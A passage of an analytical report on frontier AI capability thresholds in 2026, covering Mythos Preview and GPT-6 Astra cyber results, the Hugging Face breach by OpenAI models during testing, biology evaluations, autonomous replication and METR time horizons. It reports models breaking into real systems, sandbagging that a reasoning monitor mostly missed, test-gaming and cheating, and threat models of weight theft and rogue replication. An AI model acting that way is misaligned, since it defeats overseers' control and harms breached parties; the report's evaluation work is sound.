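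Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, less than three weeks after OpenAI's High flag. Anthropic then gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Under this programme, Project Glasswing, they could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promises up to $100 million in usage credits. When it later added partners, it estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

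The company had tested the model on real software as well as on puzzles. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it read the code and experiment. Several copies of the model worked at once on different files, and another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

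The model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and uncovered several dozen other problems. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way to take control of a computer remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

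Mythos Preview improved most on earlier models at turning flaws into attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, had produced two working exploits for the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in a similar test. The testers left out some of the browser's defences, which made the test easier than a real attack. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than the older models after the testers removed them. In separate work, it combined four flaws in a web browser to escape the protections of both the browser and the operating system.

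Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these skills, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, other developers' coding models could gain similar abilities without being trained for them. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) named exploit development as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. They were most worried that the model could assemble complete attacks.

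Mythos Preview would very probably have counted as a confirmed High under OpenAI's definitions. It might even have reached Critical, since OpenAI relied on similar feats when it placed GPT-6 Astra at that level in September. An outside test provides some evidence against a Critical rating, because Mythos Preview failed to find a new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs).

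### How large the jump was

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles and was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site.

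AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six may be due to chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI's ranges, like OpenAI's, had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. The results therefore show that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but not what it could do against a well-defended one.

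AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures how long a hacking task can be, in expert working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026, its estimate had shortened to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could not tell how much longer the tasks could get before it began to fail.

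Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 arrived much sooner. Within weeks, it had also completed The Last Ones, and it beat Mythos Preview on some puzzles. This led some people to doubt that Mythos Preview was special.

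Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on June 11, explains much of the disagreement. Some comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. On this index, the version Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

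Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a huge search at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

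Epoch AI thought the practical gain was more likely to come from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Anthropic's data fit this view, as human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they checked.

The distinction affects the date of the threshold because OpenAI's definition of High includes automating both finding flaws and exploiting them. If models were already good at finding flaws in 2025, exploitation was the missing part, and the evidence of a jump in April 2026 is strongest for exploitation.

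By May, some security specialists thought the alarm had been excessive, as Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that people still had to direct the technology and check its results, which is a fair objection to talk of fully automatic hacking. The lack of a wave of attacks is weaker evidence that the alarm was excessive, because few attackers could have had access to Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* does, however, mention reports of attempts to gain unauthorized access.

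### Claude Fable 5 and the return to general release

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model to the public. It offered this model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strict safeguards for cyber, biology and AI research, while Claude Mythos 5 had looser ones. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.1 and gave only vetted people and organisations direct access to the Mythos form.

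Anthropic's view of the danger had not changed. It had monitored requests from Mythos Preview's partners without blocking them, because it had vetted the partners and they needed the model's full abilities. It had also said in April that it wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before any wider release. Fable 5's safeguards were broad and imprecise. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz estimated that they interrupted about 5% of ordinary requests, which then went to the older Claude Opus. He thought this was reasonable, since the realistic alternative was to use Opus for everything.

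Other developers' models limited how long such restrictions could help. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. Also in June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these abilities from attackers.

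## July to September 2026: cyber reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold before biology does

OpenAI flagged a model as High in biology almost seven months before it flagged one as High in cyber, but cyber reached Critical first. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold in cyber. Two days later, it published biology tests in which the same model fell short of Critical every time.

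A model reaches Critical in cyber under OpenAI's framework if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, and build working exploits "of all severity levels" for them in many hardened critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. "Hardened" means well protected, but the definition does not specify how well. For High, the targets need only be "reasonably hardened", so Critical presumably requires better-protected ones.

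### The Hugging Face breach and the dispute over it

In July 2026, during a test of the models' hacking ability, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on July 21. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest public model, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. It reported in the system card that the model had been unable to carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. After the breach, several outside experts doubted that the models were still below Critical.

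Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, interviewed three AI safety experts. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the internal model very much appeared to meet the definition of Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he saw room for dispute in the words "all severity levels". They might require an exploit of the highest severity, such as one that gives control of an operating system's kernel, and it was unclear whether the breach had involved one.

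The critics' case is better under the second part of the definition than under the first. The first part requires that a model can break into "many" systems, which a single breach cannot show. The second part instead requires a new strategy and a hardened target, and few people outside the two companies could judge in July whether the breach involved either. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level and promised a technical report instead.

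Johnson also accused OpenAI of neglecting safeguards that its framework already required at the High threshold. In February, critics had claimed that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required protections against a model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that the framework required these only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning long sequences of actions without human direction, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. Johnson argued that the July models had clearly shown it.

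OpenAI has never publicly given the prototype a level. On August 7, it wrote that it had assessed earlier models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", at High, and that Astra had played no part in the breach. On September 1, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was "designating" at Critical, but an earlier internal model may already have had the ability. Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios.

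### From the August warning to release

OpenAI tested Astra over a few days, concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, as a precaution, the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

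For a Critical model, the framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. By August 18, OpenAI had paused many tasks that used Astra but continued those that met its new security requirements. After the Hugging Face breach, it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

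Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when the safeguards counted as specified. OpenAI had listed stricter controls in its first announcement, including isolated test environments and monitoring of all Astra's tool use. Eleven days later, it had defined stronger security requirements for its research systems but had only started to put them in place. A strict reader of the framework would probably have expected OpenAI to stop all work on Astra at least until it had defined those requirements.

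OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. Its safeguards had to cover both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions nobody had requested. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions, but still released a version of the model to the general public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes that version as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

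### The evidence that Astra was at Critical

In the Astra system card, OpenAI reported that it had retired the tests it had used for High, the hacking puzzles and CVE-Bench, because its models now scored close to the maximum. It replaced them with harder benchmarks and expert-supervised attempts to hack real software.

One of the new benchmarks, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Astra scored 100%, but it may have relied partly on memory. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended, so Astra could not have learned the answers in training. Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating far less text. It also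 discovered two zero-days during the test.

The supervised assessments are the most relevant to OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, standard research tools, and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. The supervising experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or tell the model where to look.

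Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, and asked the model to adapt its attack. It succeeded against the official release after another 12 hours. The experts had identified the problem with the first target, but they did not contribute to the attack itself. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. These results answered the doubt Johnson had raised in July about the most serious kind of exploit, at least for Astra.

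Irregular found a similar jump. Its FrontierCyber benchmark uses current software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no intended route to the goal. The table combines results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and two of OpenAI's tests.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attacks on real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
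| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Average success in long, multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion challenges (Irregular) | Average success in avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Working out how a program functions without its source code, in four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Breaking software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

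Astra completed nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none in February. The exception to this improvement was evasion, which barely changed from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had earlier said that severe attacks require avoiding detection, among other things, so the lack of progress affects how dangerous the model would be against actively defended targets.

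### Whether Astra's targets were "hardened"

Irregular wrote that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra also solved none of the seven FrontierCyber challenges in the top tier, Elite. These results seem at first to conflict with OpenAI's decision, because both parts of the Critical definition require hardened targets.

OpenAI's experts watched Astra defeat the official release of a browser, and Irregular's results do not disprove that. The tests also differed. OpenAI's assessment included a browser protection called the content sandbox, but the setup for one of Irregular's successful browser tests had switched it off, so that attack would not have worked by itself against an ordinary installation. OpenAI also let many copies of the model work for more than a day, which may explain part of the difference in results.

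Seven failures on the Elite challenges are limited evidence. If those challenges were a fair sample of the hardest targets, a model able to solve a third of such targets would still fail all seven about 6% of the time ((2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.059). Irregular also sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty, and the predictions were imperfect. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges and 30% of the Medium ones, but 39% of the Hard ones.

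The conflict is more serious over the word "many". OpenAI described two supervised successes against hardened targets, one browser and one operating system. Its other results show that Astra was good at the necessary skills. Irregular saw the model find zero-days in phones and databases, but did not count any target in its tests as fully hardened. OpenAI's summary of its decision mentions "many well-protected systems" and leaves out the requirement for exploits of all severity levels. Under a strict reading, the published evidence shows that Astra could defeat some hardened systems and makes it likely, but not certain, that it could defeat many.

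OpenAI was still right to apply the Critical safeguards. The first part of the definition describes an ability that would be catastrophic if a model had it in full, and waiting for a dozen more successes against real software would have added little protection. But the flag counts as confirmed only because OpenAI accepted this amount of evidence. Another company could have classified Irregular's results as "cannot rule out".

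### Biology at the Critical level

A model reaches Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat, using laboratory equipment, without human intervention. OpenAI thought the main obstacles included coming up with original ideas and designing new pathogens. Its four tests at this level covered only design, and used harmless stand-ins.

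| Test | What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsid packaging | How well altered versions of a viral shell package their contents | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Protein function | How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cell entry | How well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of other mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Co-evolution | Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses and their hosts' DNA evolve | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

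Astra came closest to OpenAI's threshold on capsid packaging, a test scored by how well the predicted ranking matches laboratory results. A simple, freely available protein model scores 0.288, and Astra covered about three quarters of the distance between that score and the threshold. But GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 0.529, so OpenAI's models did not improve on this test in the months when they improved so much at hacking. On cell entry, they gained only 0.02.

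OpenAI based the packaging threshold on guidance from experts inside and outside the company, and used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set the other three. It called all four preliminary and expected to change them. If it had set the packaging threshold at 0.50, both models would have passed. The other three gaps are larger, so moderate changes to those thresholds would probably have made no difference.

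Astra also fell short on two older tests that OpenAI was about to retire. In one, it had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, and it scored zero. The format probably accounts for some of this result, because OpenAI did not tell the models how many proteins were correct, and someone who knew that exactly one was could score 20% by guessing. OpenAI found that some earlier versions of Astra had worked out the number from a variable name in the test's software.

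These results measure the model's ability only if it was trying. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge without being caught, a monitor that read its reasoning detected less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance. A low score is therefore weaker reassurance than it was in 2025. OpenAI reported no sign that Astra had deliberately underperformed on the biology tests, and the older model's similar scores suggest that it had not.

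Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds for the High level on three of four tests. It exceeded one of the three, the 80% threshold for tacit laboratory knowledge, only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised its score from 63% to 90%. OpenAI still described the High classification as a precaution and wrote that further laboratory studies might change it.

Biology therefore led at the lower threshold and cyber at the upper one, but on different kinds of evidence. More than a year after its first flag for biology, OpenAI had not confirmed that any model was at High there. In cyber it had confirmed the level above. (In AI self-improvement, Astra was still below High.)

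### What SecureBio found

SecureBio tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI published a summary in the system card. Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest result SecureBio had seen. On two other tests of biological knowledge, it scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol or lower.

The gains were clearer when the model had to carry out a task. When SecureBio asked it to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model in SecureBio's tests to generate proteins that met its standard for designability within the test's limits on time and computing power. It produced the first answer to receive full marks on a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, but its average score on that test barely rose, and SecureBio's experts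 questioned how practical the answer was.

These findings do not contradict OpenAI's decision, but they suggest that Astra was improving at computer-based biology in ways that OpenAI's four prediction tests largely missed.

### GPT-6.2 in November

OpenAI did not change the cyber and biology levels when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. EconoTimes reported that both models are at Critical in cyber and High in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models, with no "distinct step change" in biology. Its most important finding was that an early version rarely refused requests in the screening test when the separate classifiers were switched off. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused them all.

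The new system card also began to cover parts of the Critical definition that the September tests had left out. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's account of a simulation in which the model ran several weeks of laboratory work by itself, from designing the experiment to recovering from mistakes. The simulation used harmless organisms and assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

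OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would come up with new biological threats. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known concepts in original ways. This is some evidence that the model is below Critical, but the experts were told to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. The Critical threshold is about what a model could do for an expert, who would know what to ask for and could tell a promising idea from a useless one.

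## Autonomous replication, 2023 to 2026: rising test scores without a formal flag

Autonomous replication was the first dangerous ability that outside testers looked for in a frontier model, and GPT-4 was bad at it in 2023. Models have since become much better at the separate steps, but no developer has flagged a model for replication. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each began with a threshold that covered replication, and all three had dropped or replaced it by April 2025.

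### The parts of replication

To replicate, a model needs money and computing power. It also has to obtain a copy of its weights, get that copy running on a new machine, and keep it running when somebody tries to shut it down.

An open-weight model can easily obtain its weights. A closed model would have to steal its weights from the developer's servers, which safeguards such as ASL-3 make harder. The program that ARC Evals tested in 2023 did not need the weights because it used GPT-4 through an account with a provider, but a provider can stop all copies of such a program by closing the account.

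The main test of the skills a model would need to replicate autonomously is RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI runs them in an isolated environment and simulates payment processors and cloud companies where possible.

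Scores rose quickly. AISI found that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set themselves up on new machines and keep their access afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly found that two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the other tasks. Google's tests of its Gemini models in early 2024 fit this pattern, so models seem to have become capable of the earlier steps of the process first.

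A model can average 60% across the four steps and still be weak at some of them. If it succeeds 90% of the time at two steps and 30% of the time at the other two, it completes all four in a single attempt only about 7% of the time (0.9² × 0.3² ≈ 0.073). A real model could retry the steps it failed, but outside a laboratory each failure would give somebody another chance to notice the model.

According to AISI, a model that cannot do all of RepliBench's component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that can may still fail in the real world, where it would have to do them in sequence without being caught. AISI had also seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Testers assign the tasks in RepliBench, so the rising scores are evidence of ability but do not show whether a model would try to replicate without being told to.

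### Tests of the whole process

In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed two studies of whether AI models can replicate autonomously. It treated RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't, because models had fallen short on the component tasks, and a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, which used fewer but more integrated scenarios, as weak evidence that they can. No model in either study kept replicating without human help through a realistic series of obstacles, such as having to acquire resources, evade detection and add computing power. The review called the remaining gap "substantial". But both studies date from 2025, so this verdict may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

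Some tests use a much easier kind of replication. In one from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent manages a service on a group of computers while an automated process regularly shuts parts of it down. This is a reasonable way to study persistence, but an agent that starts more copies of a service it already manages does not have to find money or get onto somebody else's machine.

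*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports that models can combine hacking with self-replication, a more worrying result. It warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release AI agents that spread by themselves, like a computer worm. Each generation of models also brings replication closer to working on cheap, widely available hardware, where it would be much harder to contain. A person could release such an agent deliberately, so the danger does not depend on a model trying to escape.

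A model that breaks into other people's computers does not need to earn money, pass identity checks or rent a server to replicate. The Hugging Face breach and the tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that models had become much better at such break-ins by September 2026. Astra's gains against software like OpenAI's own suggest that it was also becoming easier for a model to steal its own weights. But Irregular had seen almost no progress in evading detection, so models were probably still weakest at persistence.

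### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that AI agents often have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any one of them. If so, the length of the tasks a model can finish should help indicate whether it could carry out a long operation such as replication.

METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly the form

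P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a human expert needs, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It is a measure of difficulty and not of how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people do.

A model with a time horizon of several hours is not necessarily reliable on tasks that long. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 30 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.82, and on that curve the model would succeed 90% of the time only at tasks of about 11 minutes or less. Retrying would not always help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded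 at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Result published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Over 16 hours |
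| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours to over 270 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026 and again for the November update, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the growth is far larger than these changes are likely to explain. In March 2025, METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months over the long run, which is roughly threefold growth in a year, and about every four months more recently, which is roughly eightfold. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months as of November 2026, or about tenfold growth in a year.

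The individual figures became much less certain as the models improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that prediction much too conservative. According to The Decoder, when METR tested Mythos Preview, only five of METR's 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more, and METR declined to give a precise figure above 16 hours.

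Apparent cheating by models made their time horizons harder to estimate. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts with apparent cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier, the same choice had changed the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

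METR added much longer tasks for its November update, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still described abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in its full title. Faisal also reported that models still did worse than people on open-ended work that required judgement. This matters for replication because an escaped model would have no clear instructions and no automatic check on whether it had succeeded.

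### What METR concluded about the risk

METR calls autonomous replication that can withstand attempts to shut it down "rogue replication". In its 2025 reviews of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to become capable of this in the near future unless progress sped up sharply.

For the second review, METR projected the trend in OpenAI's time horizons six months ahead. It used the upper end of the plausible range and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI already had better models internally. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for rogue replication.

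Its main reason was that a replicating model would have opponents, such as police and fraud investigators, looking for it. The model would have to be reliable at work far more complex than METR's tasks. METR had also seen agents do worse in messy situations than their scores suggested. An agent might solve an hour-long programming problem and still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a party.

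By May 2026, METR had measured Mythos Preview's time horizon at over 16 hours, more than the worst case it had projected for April. The projection was for OpenAI's models, and Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, so it was not strictly wrong, but the result suggests that such estimates go out of date quickly. By November, when GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a working week, the leading models had clearly passed the 20 hours that METR had treated as safe. This does not mean they could replicate, because METR had never said what horizon would be enough.

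METR also relied on OpenAI's unverified statements that nothing in training had encouraged the model to hide its abilities. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the review before publication.

METR had better access in early 2026, when it studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorised deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running despite a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

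### How the thresholds disappeared

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a model would reach Critical, the highest level for autonomy, if it could survive and replicate profitably in the outside world with minimal human instruction. OpenAI removed that threshold in April 2025 when it made replication a research category, partly because there was no mature threat model, meaning a detailed account of how replication would lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) accordingly gives threshold decisions only for cyber, biology and self-improvement.

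In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its early threshold for replication with a checkpoint, which a model would reach once it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic regarded this ability as a step towards both automated AI research and replication. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more testing and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically require stronger ones. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, in the middle of that range.

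The formal threshold Anthropic added was for AI research. Replication now comes up mostly in the company's work on sabotage. Its 2025 sabotage risk report covered nine ways sabotage could lead to disaster. METR, which reviewed the report, lists a model stealing its own weights and operating independently as one of them.

Google's first framework, in May 2024, had a critical capability level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. In February 2025, Google dropped that level and added levels for deceptive alignment, the danger that a model deliberately undermines human control. The closest level in its current framework, a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, doesn't require a model to be able to copy itself, and a model that copied itself clumsily might not reach it.

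### Two explanations for the missing flag

One explanation is that autonomous replication lags behind the other abilities. The evidence for this was good up to early 2026. AISI found models weakest at the later steps, and METR, with unusually good access, found that models could not defend a large deployment. The evidence after that is thinner, because AISI's scores date from 2025 and models have since improved greatly at hacking and long tasks. Irregular's results on evasion are the best recent reason to think that models still cannot fully replicate.

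The other explanation is that since April 2025 none of the three developers has had a threshold for replication. If a model replicated successfully in a test, none of their policies would require the company to flag it for that ability alone, though a related threshold might still require the company to act. OpenAI, for example, already applies its Critical safeguards to Astra because of the model's hacking ability, and these include protection against harmful actions that nobody requested. The missing flag therefore affects OpenAI's safeguards less than it affects the public record, which has no date for replication to compare with those for biology and cyber.

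Even with the old thresholds, a confirmed flag would have been unlikely by November 2026, because nobody had shown a model surviving and spreading against real opposition. A precautionary flag would have been more likely. In 2025 METR could still argue that models' time horizons were too short for replication, which is the kind of evidence a developer needs to rule out a threshold. By mid-2026 METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on those horizons, so a developer that still had a replication threshold would have found it much harder to say that its best model was below it.

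## AI research automation, 2025 to November 2026

Unlike autonomous replication, AI research automation still has its own threshold at OpenAI. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The worry is that such a model could speed up the arrival of every other dangerous ability and leave less time to build safeguards. The policies on biology and cyber mostly address misuse by outsiders, whereas the developer's own staff would be the ones using this ability.

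### How developers test research ability

Developers test models on parts of a research engineer's job because no test can show directly that a model is as capable as a research engineer. In December 2025, OpenAI had GPT-5.2 reproduce its employees' code changes, enter machine-learning competitions and replicate published AI papers. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 train small language models, build a compiler and train a controller for a four-legged robot. Anthropic also surveyed its staff about how they used the model.

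OpenAI introduced a new set of tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026 because models were scoring close to the maximum on one older test and some problems in another had turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions. It used the new set again for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Share of bugs solved |
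| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips | Correctness, and speed compared with a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one chip | Share of training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a raw open-source model within five hours on one chip | Share of the gap to a finished version closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank against a set of strong reference solutions |

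The debugging test is probably the closest to daily research. Each bug had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. Such bugs waste computing power and delay experiments. OpenAI expects improvement to appear early on this test, because debugging often means searching through a lot of information but doesn't require new infrastructure. The test also includes six tasks from safety work, in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour or a faulty training environment from a real experiment without being told what to look for.

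The low-level code in KernelGen consists of kernels, small programs that run basic calculations on a chip. Faster kernels let a company run more experiments on the same chips. The hardware is OpenAI's own, so a model's training data probably contains few public examples of code for it.

In NanoGPT, the score is

(*t*₀ − *t*) / *t*₀

where *t*₀ is the training time of the program OpenAI supplies and *t* is the time after the model has changed it. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that it trains about 3.6 times as fast as the original. Later gains look small on this scale. A model that doubled the speed of the best human solution would score only about 86%.

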